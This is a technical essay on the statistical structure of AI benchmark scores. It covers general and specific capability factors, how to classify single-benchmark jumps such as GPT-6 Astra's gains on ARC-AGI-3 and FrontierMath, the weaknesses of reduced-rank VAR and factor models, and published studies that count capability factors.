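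The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI ran a parallel analysis, which keeps only components larger than those found in random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise.

The second component has positive weights on tests in which a model operates software or manages a long task, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

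This is weaker evidence for the one-factor view than it first appears, because a component that looks like noise in a parallel analysis may not be measurement error. If there were real progress on all 39 benchmarks, but at different times and for different reasons, it would spread over many small components. A parallel analysis couldn't distinguish these from random numbers, because it only detects movement that benchmarks share. The half of the variance outside the first component could therefore contain a lot of real progress on single benchmarks, or very little. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably also makes the first component look somewhat larger than it is.

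### A deep or a contingent world

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of the abilities at once.

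AI progress has been narrow at some times and general at others. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same whether progress was narrow or general.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI acknowledges that this evidence is weak, since Claudiness, the second component, barely stands out from noise. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be better evidence, but that spending could still be producing broad improvements. A more direct test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and see whether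 scores on it follow general capability. However, outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. Their choice of benchmark would also be biased, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

The best reply in favour of a deep factor is that how strongly two benchmarks correlate depends surprisingly little on whether they test the same subject. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and maths were separate skills, we might expect a much larger gap. Someone who thinks the correlation is contingent can answer that developers fund every category at the same time, so newer models beat older ones in all of them.

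Model size provides a cleaner test, because adding parameters doesn't target any particular skill. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. In their preferred model, the chance of a right answer depends on a general factor $g$ and a factor $s_k$ specific to benchmark $k$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sigma(a_g\,g+a_k\,s_k-b).$$

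Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question and the two $a$ coefficients are its loadings. The researchers then estimated how model size and training choices affect each factor, while allowing for differences between the groups that submitted the models.

| Difference between models | General factor | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Maths (MATH Level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
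| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| Instruction tuning with a chat template | −0.22 | +1.82 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

Model size mostly raises the general factor, as the deep view predicts (although larger models may also have had better training data). But size does not raise the factor specific to IFEval, while instruction tuning raises it a great deal. Instruction tuning is also associated with a fall of 1.03 in the factor specific to MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. So there seems to be a strong general factor along with some skills that developers have to work on separately.

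The specific parts matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general factor alone, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% remained in the top tenth. Models in a frontier series therefore tend to have unusually large specific parts and lucky errors, so benchmark-specific movement should be greater in frontier series than in a panel of typical models.

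The reasons for a forecast also differ between the two worlds. In the contingent world, the shared factor is largely the industry's budget and its decision to work on everything. Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue in that world only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. A factor model fitted to past scores would give the same forecast in both worlds, and its forecast would not reflect a change in priorities until scores had changed.

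### Why a single benchmark jumps

Targeted training is the most obvious cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of that model's progress to "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, one of the professional tests, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the web research test BrowseComp, the score rose only from 90.4% to 91.5%. These figures fit the explanation but can't establish it, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models.

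Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can raise scores on one kind of question without much effect on others. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks, including MATH and GSM8K. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, the models fell well short of an "oracle" upper bound, but after reinforcement learning they almost reached it. Evidently, a model can learn a type of question so well that new examples are no harder than old ones. Good results on unseen questions of that type therefore don't show how well it handles other types.

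Contamination means that test questions or their answers have reached the training data. OpenAI worried about this on ExploitBench, where models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new version may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove that contamination raised the old ones. But Astra still led by 2.4 logits, so contamination with the older vulnerabilities can't fully explain its lead.

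New tools can also produce a real jump, for example by letting a model run code or preserve its reasoning between steps. But a jump that occurs because an evaluator changed the test conditions counts as one of the measurement changes described earlier.

### A rule for classing jumps

A large rise on one benchmark may just be what general progress implies. To find out, the analyst can subtract the change that the model's other scores predict. On the logit scale, the benchmark-specific part of a change is

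$$J_b=\Delta\,\text{logit}(s_b)-\alpha_b\,\Delta C_{-b},$$

where $s_b$ is the score, $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, and $\Delta C_{-b}$ is the change in capability estimated without benchmark $b$. If $J_b$ is well outside sampling error, the jump is specific. If several maths tests have similar values of $J_b$ at the same time, the analyst should suspect a maths factor instead.

The estimate of the shared change should leave out the benchmark being checked for a jump. With only four scores of equal slope and noise, a specific jump of 4 logits in one of them would raise the estimated shared change by 1 logit and make the jump look smaller than it was. Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark at any ECI value, which allow a rough version of the rule. The index includes the benchmark itself, so the curves tend to understate specific jumps.

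The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful test because OpenAI published scores for Astra and Sol on many benchmarks at once. Some of them are in this table.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.43 |
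| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 9.4 |

OpenAI's launch page has 24 such pairs, excluding internal and alignment tests, composite indices and tests on which Astra scored 100%. The median change is about 0.5 logits, which is close to what the ECI implies. Lee gives Sol an ECI of 162 and Astra 166, and four points add 0.3 logits on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and 0.8 on one with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's. The individual changes vary greatly around the median, and differences in slope can explain only some of that variation.

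The developer also reported these figures itself, and each is the highest score across several effort settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who co-wrote *AI Cartography*, on re-running tests under different conditions to get higher scores. If OpenAI put more effort into improving some scores than others, that alone would create some apparent jumps.

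#### ARC-AGI-3, September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Sol scored 7.8%, and Astra's ECI is four points higher than Sol's. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, Astra would have scored about 16%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

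These two results differ by 6.4 logits, so most of the apparent jump comes from the setup. In a footnote, OpenAI reports changed settings for Astra but not for Sol. If Sol used the standard software, a benchmark-specific gain of just over 2 logits remains. Astra's scores on the older ARC-AGI tests rose by only 0.4 and 0.5 logits, so they show no sign of a wider gain in abstract reasoning.

#### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

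The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

There were several steps between the two endpoints, which on their own make this look like an enormous jump. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so the old scores need the ECI's correction for faulty problems before they can be compared with the new ones.

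| Model | Published score | Corrected score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 8% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 21% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 63% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The steps range from 1.1 to 2.1 logits. To classify the last one, the analyst needs a slope, which can be roughly estimated from two earlier models. The corrected score rose by 2.9 logits between GPT-5 Pro and Sol. If GPT-5's ECI of 150 is used for GPT-5 Pro, the two models are 12 ECI points apart and the slope is 0.24 logits per point. GPT-5 Pro was probably somewhat more capable than GPT-5, which would make the true slope steeper. With the estimated slope, the predicted score for a model with an ECI of 164 is 89%. Claude Fable 5.1 has that ECI and scored 88%, although it comes from a different developer.

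For Astra, the line predicts 93%, or 38 of the 41 private problems, and it solved 40. The two extra problems are well within sampling error, so on this evidence the last step was mainly shared with other benchmarks. Astra's value of 170 on the maths version of the ECI implies 97%, which removes the gap, though its FrontierMath score probably helped to set that value.

The answer depends on which index is used. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra and Sol level at 61 on its broad Intelligence Index. If general capability didn't change, the expected score is still 83%, and Astra solved six more problems than the shared factor can explain. Most of the longer-term rise on Tier 4 was shared, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made large gains there while their scores on other tests were also rising.

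Contamination doesn't seem to explain the rise either. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Yet GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but leaked answers would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

#### A single card, September 2026

The clearest benchmark-specific jump comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models play an obscure card-based board game ten times, keep notes, and try to complete up to 21 objectives in their last two attempts. Epoch AI wanted to measure learning from experience. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, frontier models showed little sign of such learning and scored far below expert humans.

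Astra then found how to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's planning. In an update listed on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen report that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card and found that the ban had no significant effect on several other leading models.

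Finding the trick took skill, and the best human player used it too. Still, the size of the jump depended on one feature of one game, and no index of general capability could have predicted it. Because of the ban, a frontier series for this benchmark also needs a break in September 2026, or the old record will hide later progress.

### What a jump does to a reduced-rank VAR

The three-benchmark model from earlier has loadings $A=(0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.3)$ and weights $B=(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ for maths, coding and science. Suppose all three are on trend, and then a new training method raises maths by 1.0 logit and affects nothing else. The factor becomes $0.5\times1.0=0.5$, and next quarter's forecasts are

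$$0.5\times(0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.3)=(0.45,\ 0.30,\ 0.15).$$

If the gain lasts, the correct forecasts are 1.0 for maths and 0 for coding and science. The model forecasts less than half of the gain for maths and wrongly raises its forecasts for coding and science. The same error recurs every quarter while maths stays 1.0 above its trend, because each forecast starts from the latest scores.

If science gains 1.0 instead, the factor stays at zero, because science has no weight in it. All three forecasts are zero, including the one for science. The model therefore forecasts that a lasting gain will vanish within a quarter. This can be absurd for a frontier series, because records can't fall. Suppose the science trend is at 60% and rises by 0.3 logits a quarter. The jump takes the record to 80%, but the model forecasts a record of 67% for the next quarter.

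Better weights can't solve this problem. A rank-two model of 30 benchmarks always has 28 independent patterns of deviation that leave both factors at zero, and it forecasts that all of them will disappear immediately.

To carry forward a lasting gain in one benchmark, the coefficient matrix must give that benchmark a weight near 1 on its own last value and little weight in other forecasts. If any benchmark might have such a gain, every benchmark needs its own weight, and the matrix takes the form

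$$\Pi=D+AB',$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of own weights. Persistent specific parts gave the dynamic factor model the same full-rank form. Forcing the whole matrix to have a low rank is therefore a mistake if specific gains last, even when there are only a few shared factors.

### How one jump tilts the loadings

Jumps also damage the estimates. Suppose the analyst already knows $B$ and estimates the loading of science by least squares from 15 transitions. The true loading is 0.3, the squared factor values add up to 3.75, and science jumps by 2.0 logits in a quarter that follows a factor value of 0.8. The jump changes the estimated loading by

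$$\frac{2.0\times0.8}{3.75}=0.43,$$

from 0.3 to 0.73. If the factor had been −0.8 in the previous quarter, the estimate would have fallen to −0.13, and the model would forecast a decline in science whenever the factor was above zero. The timing of one unrelated event can thus determine even the sign.

Principal components have a similar weakness. Suppose three series of quarterly changes each have a variance of one and correlations of 0.5 with the others, so the first component weights them equally. Adding an unrelated jump of four standard deviations to one series in one of 16 quarters nearly doubles that series' variance and raises its share of the squared weights from 33% to 65%. Standardising the series afterwards overcorrects, lowering the share to 28%, because the jump also weakens that series' correlations with the other two.

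### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add each benchmark's own last value as a predictor. Suppose each benchmark's last value gets a weight of 0.8 in its own forecast, and the shared part keeps the same weights $B$ but has smaller loadings of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The table compares forecasts for maths, coding and science, in that order.

| Deviation from trend this quarter | Rank-one forecast | Forecast with own weights |
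|---|---|---|
| Maths up 1.0 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Science up 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.80 |
| All three up 1.0 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 |

However, the model also carries measurement errors forward. If the maths jump came from a lucky run and the next quarter's score is back on trend, the forecast of 0.86 is much worse than 0.45. Own weights are also hard to estimate from short series. With 15 transitions and an estimated mean, the least-squares estimate of a true weight of 0.8 is roughly 0.6 on average. It may be better to set the weights near 1 in advance and move them only if the data provide strong evidence for doing so.

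Fitting the reduced-rank model to quarterly changes instead of deviations from trend would let every benchmark keep its gains by default, including the 1.0 in science. But the model would also forecast faster progress on every benchmark after the maths jump. With the original $A$ and $B$ applied to changes, the forecast further gains would eventually reach 1.8 logits in maths, 1.2 in coding and 0.6 in science.

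Low-rank-plus-sparse models are more flexible. Their sparse part can include a diagonal matrix, which for 30 benchmarks has only 30 nonzero entries out of 900, as well as a few direct links between related tests. However, the usual penalty pulls all the sparse entries towards zero, which again makes benchmark-specific gains fade too fast. An analyst can instead penalise departures from an own weight of 1, but narrow factors are still hard to separate from the sparse part.

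Robust estimation limits the influence of large errors on the loadings. The Huber loss, a common version, squares small errors but counts errors beyond a threshold in proportion to their size. With a threshold of 1.0 logit and no other errors, the science loading in the earlier example would be 0.56 instead of 0.73, still far from 0.3. Astra's scores show a larger benefit from resisting outliers. The mean of the 24 changes is 1.2 logits, more than twice the median, mainly because of ARC-AGI-3.

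But robust methods discount outliers whether they are accidents or the start of a new trend. If reinforcement learning suddenly speeds up progress in maths, a robust method will discount the first few large gains. The Huber loss also doesn't protect against jumps in last quarter's scores, which enter the model as predictors. Even with correct loadings, a rank-one model will spread the next maths jump to other benchmarks.

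None of these methods predicts when a jump will happen, but a forecaster can allow for one in the interval. For example, suppose a benchmark is at 60%, with a trend of 0.3 logits a quarter and ordinary errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits over a year. The median forecast for a year ahead is 83%, with a 90% interval from 65% to 93%. Adding a 5% chance each quarter of a lasting jump of 2.0 logits gives a 19% chance of at least one jump within the year. The median rises only to 86%, and the 90% interval becomes 66% to 98%. Most of the change is at the top of the interval, where the share of wrong answers falls from 7% to 2%.

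The 5% chance of a jump is difficult to estimate. A panel of 30 benchmarks over 15 quarterly transitions has 450 opportunities for a jump, so at that rate it would contain about 22. But a release such as Astra can produce several jumps in the same week, and these provide less information than the same number of separate jumps would. The probability also depends on what developers choose to work on next, which is hard to predict from past scores.

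## How many factors remain beyond the shared upward trend

Strong correlations between benchmarks are the main reason to expect a few shared factors, but benchmarks can correlate strongly just because they all rise. Suppose two unrelated benchmarks each gain 0.5 logits a quarter for 16 quarters, and every score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The steady rise gives each series a variance of about 5.31, and the noise adds only 0.25. The expected correlation is therefore about

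$$\frac{5.31}{5.31+0.25}\approx0.96.$$

If the analyst subtracts each benchmark's own straight line, the correlation falls to zero on average.

A larger panel makes the mistake more convincing. With 30 such benchmarks, the first principal component explains about 96% of the variation. Parallel analysis would count it as a factor because its random comparison data have no trend. After the analyst subtracts each benchmark's trend line, the first component typically explains about 18%, which is what chance produces in a panel of this size.

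The rise reflects real improvement in AI systems. Each benchmark's own history already shows that it gains 0.5 logits a quarter, so the other 29 benchmarks can improve its forecast only if they all also move together around their trends.

### Series that wander

Real benchmark series don't follow straight lines, so subtracting lines may not be enough. A series may instead behave like a random walk, in which every quarter brings an unpredictable change that never fades. Onatski and Wang (2021) show in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that when a large set of wandering series has no factors in common, a few principal components still absorb nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors indicate that a few exist. Tests on what is left after removing these false factors also often suggest that it doesn't wander, as if the factors had explained the wandering.

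In a large panel of independent random walks with equally large shocks, covering 16 quarters, the first principal component explains about 61% of the variation, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first is a slow rise or fall over the whole period, and the second falls and then recovers, or the reverse. Most wandering series look roughly like a mixture of such curves, even if they are unrelated.

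*Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024) finds the same problem in series that return to their average very slowly. Removing a trend from each benchmark therefore doesn't rule out false factors if deviations from it last for years.

Onatski and Wang advise always comparing results for levels with results for changes. The quarterly changes of unrelated random walks are independent, so the false factors disappear. But using changes can hide a real factor, because each change contains the noise from two quarters. Suppose two benchmarks share a lasting shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 each quarter, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared part of a quarterly change has a variance of 0.09 and the noise has a variance of 0.50, so the two benchmarks' changes have a correlation of only 0.15. With 15 changes, a single pair's correlation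 of that size can't be distinguished from zero.

Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, propose forecasting each series from its own past and looking for factors in the forecast errors, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which series are nonstationary. For quarterly data, they normally forecast eight quarters ahead from four past values. A 16-quarter panel would leave five usable quarters to estimate five coefficients, including the intercept, so the regression would fit perfectly and every error would be zero.

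For short samples, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shorter horizon, such as one period, which would leave 12 usable quarters. They warn that a shorter horizon probably requires a separate correction for outliers. A long horizon sums many shocks, so a single large one matters less, but a one-quarter horizon does not dampen benchmark jumps in this way.

### Common trends and cointegration

A common trend is a random walk that drives several benchmarks. Suppose maths and science follow the same random walk, with equal loadings, apart from deviations that fade. Both scores can drift arbitrarily far, but the gap between them keeps returning to the same level. Statisticians call such series cointegrated. $N$ benchmarks with $k$ common trends have $N-k$ independent linear combinations that, like this gap, keep returning to a fixed level.

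Subtracting last quarter's scores from both sides of a VAR with coefficient matrix $\Pi$ gives

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=c+(\Pi-I)\,y_{t-1}+u_t.$$

The left side contains the next changes. The gaps help to predict these changes because gaps tend to close, but the level of a common trend doesn't, because a random walk is equally likely to rise or fall from any level. The matrix $\Pi-I$ therefore uses $N-k$ combinations of past scores and has rank $N-k$.

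The rank of $\Pi$ itself depends on how fast the gaps close, as three models of two benchmarks show.

| Weight on own last score | Weight on the other score | Common or separate trends | Rank of $\Pi-I$ | Rank of $\Pi$ | A gap of 1 logit after one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Two separate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | One common | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One common | 1 | 1 | 0 |

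Having few common trends is therefore different from having a low-rank coefficient matrix. A single common trend gives a rank-one matrix only if every gap closes within a quarter. A rank-one model also need not contain a random walk, as in the earlier three-benchmark example, where the factor kept only 75% of its value each quarter.

In a large panel, even knowing for certain that the benchmarks share a single trend would hardly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. If 30 benchmarks have one common trend, $\Pi-I$ has rank 29 and 899 free parameters, compared with 900 for an unrestricted matrix and 59 for a rank-one $\Pi$.

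In a short panel, it is also hard to tell whether the gap between two benchmarks closes. If the gap follows a random walk, all of it carries over from one quarter to the next. But with 15 transitions and an estimated mean, the least-squares estimate of the share that carries over would average only about 0.7, so an analyst could easily mistake two separate trends for one.

Hamilton and colleagues describe two methods designed for this problem. Bai and Ng's method finds factors in the changes and adds them up over time. The method by Barigozzi and co-authors applies loadings estimated from changes to detrended levels. It can recover common trends, but it needs a regular panel of series over time, whereas most published factor counts for AI come from tables with one row per model.

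### Filling gaps with two factors

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* presents one of the most thorough of these counts. The researchers started with public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, as they stood in May 2026. They then removed near-duplicates, models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the table.

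One study estimated the number of factors by hiding some scores, predicting them with low-rank models and comparing the errors. Rank two gave the lowest error in both percentages and logits. A second test left the newest 17 models out of the training data and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank two was still best in logits, while ranks one to three did about equally well in percentages.

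The researchers also looked at small parts of the table with no missing scores. In one with 42 models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 90.4% of the variation and the first two explained 97.6%. In another with six models and 13 benchmarks, the first two explained 95.9%. That last figure is high partly because six models can differ in at most five independent directions. Even unrelated scores would put roughly two-thirds of the variation into the first two components.

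The first component of the completed table is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign and fairly similar size. The second separates long-context and coding tests from competition maths and tests of web research by agents. Models' scores on it don't track overall capability, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranks above GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI data also found a general component and a much weaker second one, though with a different pattern of loadings.

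BenchPress, the paper's gap-filling tool, is slightly richer than a two-factor model. On its standardised logit scale, it predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat x_{mb}=\text{overall mean}+\text{model offset}_m+\text{benchmark offset}_b+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

The model offset works like a general factor with equal loadings on every benchmark. BenchPress therefore describes each model with the offset and two other numbers, which allow its relative strengths to vary across benchmarks.

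With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10 points when each benchmark's average on the logit scale was used as the prediction. BenchPress was also more accurate than benchmark medians on two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever. On an August 2026 version of the original table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

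A stricter test covered 27 models released between early 2025 and the arrival of GPT-5.1 in November. BenchPress predicted each model's remaining scores using only older models' results and a few of its own. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

However, these figures count the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, the reported median is the eighth-smallest of the 20 real errors when five scores are known, and the third-smallest of 15 when ten are known. Part of the improvement from one known score to ten therefore comes from the added zeros. The 4.6-point figure doesn't have this problem, because it covers only hidden scores.

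### Why gap-filling is not forecasting

BenchPress can predict a new model's coding score from its maths and science scores. A forecaster in December 2026 can't predict next year's coding score this way, because next year's maths and science scores don't exist yet either. Even in the strict test on 27 models, BenchPress needed at least one result from the model it was predicting.

Nothing in the equation connects one release with the next. An analyst could shuffle the release dates of all 84 models, and BenchPress would fill the gaps in exactly the same way. To forecast, someone would have to add a rule for how the model offsets and the two other factors change over time, and the success of the gap-filling gives no evidence for any particular rule. (It would still be useful on release day, when a developer has published five scores and the forecaster wants to estimate the rest.)

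Correlations in a sparse table can also be based on very few models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which covers paid professional work, and WideSearch, a test for search agents. Only five models, all of them frontier models, have scores on both, and the paper attributes the high correlation to this small sample rather than to a meaningful similarity between the tests.

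Removing all other benchmarks in the target's category made no significant difference to the prediction error, so the predictions don't appear to depend on benchmarks about the same subject. This supports a strong general factor, at least for predicting missing scores. But the table contains models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, so that factor partly measures general progress over more than two years.

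### Removing the release date

*One Capability or Many* tries to separate general capability from the date. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one organisation runs every test the same way. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) that have scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate professional work or tasks that require tools.

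Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The study then extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would account for 100% of the benchmarks' shared variation by definition. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5%.

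This factor follows the calendar closely, as release date explains about half of its variation. The study therefore regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on what was left. In terms of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this removes one component:

$$\Sigma_{\text{adjusted}}=\Sigma-\sigma_d^2\,bb',$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the release dates and $b$ lists how fast each benchmark rises with time. In the example of two unrelated rising benchmarks, the subtraction would remove all of their covariance. On the real data, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor.

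The fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are consistent with no change. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. The adjustment also assumes the original scores change linearly over time, so it can't fully remove progress that follows an S-curve.

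The surviving factor is good evidence that benchmarks have more in common than their rise over time. But it could come entirely from differences between models released at the same time. Developers release large and small models in the same month, and the leaderboard lists several reasoning settings for each. A large model at high effort beats a small one at low effort on almost every test, which creates a general factor even among models released on the same date. A forecaster of frontier series can't use those differences to predict next quarter's record.

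### Predicting a benchmark that the factors haven't seen

*One Capability or Many* also tests whether several factors are useful even though parallel analysis keeps only one. It predicts each benchmark from the other 11, using either their average score or three factors estimated only from the models in the training data. With ridge regression, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 80.8%.

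With each benchmark scaled to a variance of one, the three factors cut the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). They also helped on seven of the eight other benchmarks. On the economic benchmarks, two factors cut the error by 0.021, four by 0.058 and five by 0.059, so the fifth added little.

A second linear method, elastic net, gave almost the same result as ridge, but two methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. With three factors instead of the average, the error rose by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting. Both also did slightly worse than ridge when all three methods used the average. The 96 configurations were probably too few for the trees to use three inputs well, but the study hadn't chosen a method for this comparison in advance.

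The two tests disagree partly because parallel analysis is very strict when the first factor is so strong. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for 12 benchmarks add up to 12. The first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other 11. To pass, the second had to exceed 1.57, or 64% of the remainder. It was 0.91, or 37%, which is a large share for one factor out of 11. Even with an unlimited number of models, the threshold would fall only to 1, and 0.91 would still fail.

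The gain from using three factors instead of the average doesn't prove that there are three capabilities. The average gives every benchmark the same weight. If one general factor drove all the scores but some tests were noisier than others, an index that gave the noisy tests less weight would also beat the average. The three factors let the regression choose such weights. A fairer test of the one-factor view would compare the three factors with the best possible single index.

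### Removing model size

On older leaderboards, model size plays much the same role as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns fitted an S-curve predicting each task's score from the number of parameters and correlated the residuals instead.

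Size explains part of the general factor, but a good deal of correlation remains after adjusting for it. The adjustment lowered the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it, because the sixth eigenvalue rose just above its threshold.

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. In the ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's preferred model, which lets size affect every capability and uses a version of the logit that allows for guessing, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. The difference came from the change in the scale of the scores rather than the treatment of size, since the same logit without any adjustment for size gave 41% and 37%.

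On the Artificial Analysis data, a logit transform had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The share depends on the scale, the tasks and how the factors divide the shared variation, so an analyst can't treat it as a fixed property of AI models.

Kearns's model also predicted tasks that it hadn't used to estimate capabilities. Its average squared error on the best-scoring fifth of models was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

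### A four-axis version of the capability index

A September 2026 extension of the ECI replaces its single capability with four to account for human test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many AI models show the reverse. So no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

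$$g_b+(1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\right).$$

Here $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is the benchmark's positive loading on that axis, and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The abilities add up, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another.

Only 6% of this table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Estimating four abilities from so few scores is hard, and at first, separate runs of the same fitting program found two different sets of axes. The researchers then added two assumptions. The first ranked groups of people, so that an expert in a field had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second made each new model in a family likely, but not certain, to improve on its predecessor.

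With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. But four runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis than the other six, and the two sets of runs also differed on 18 older or smaller models. A three-axis version with the same assumptions still produced two different sets of axes.

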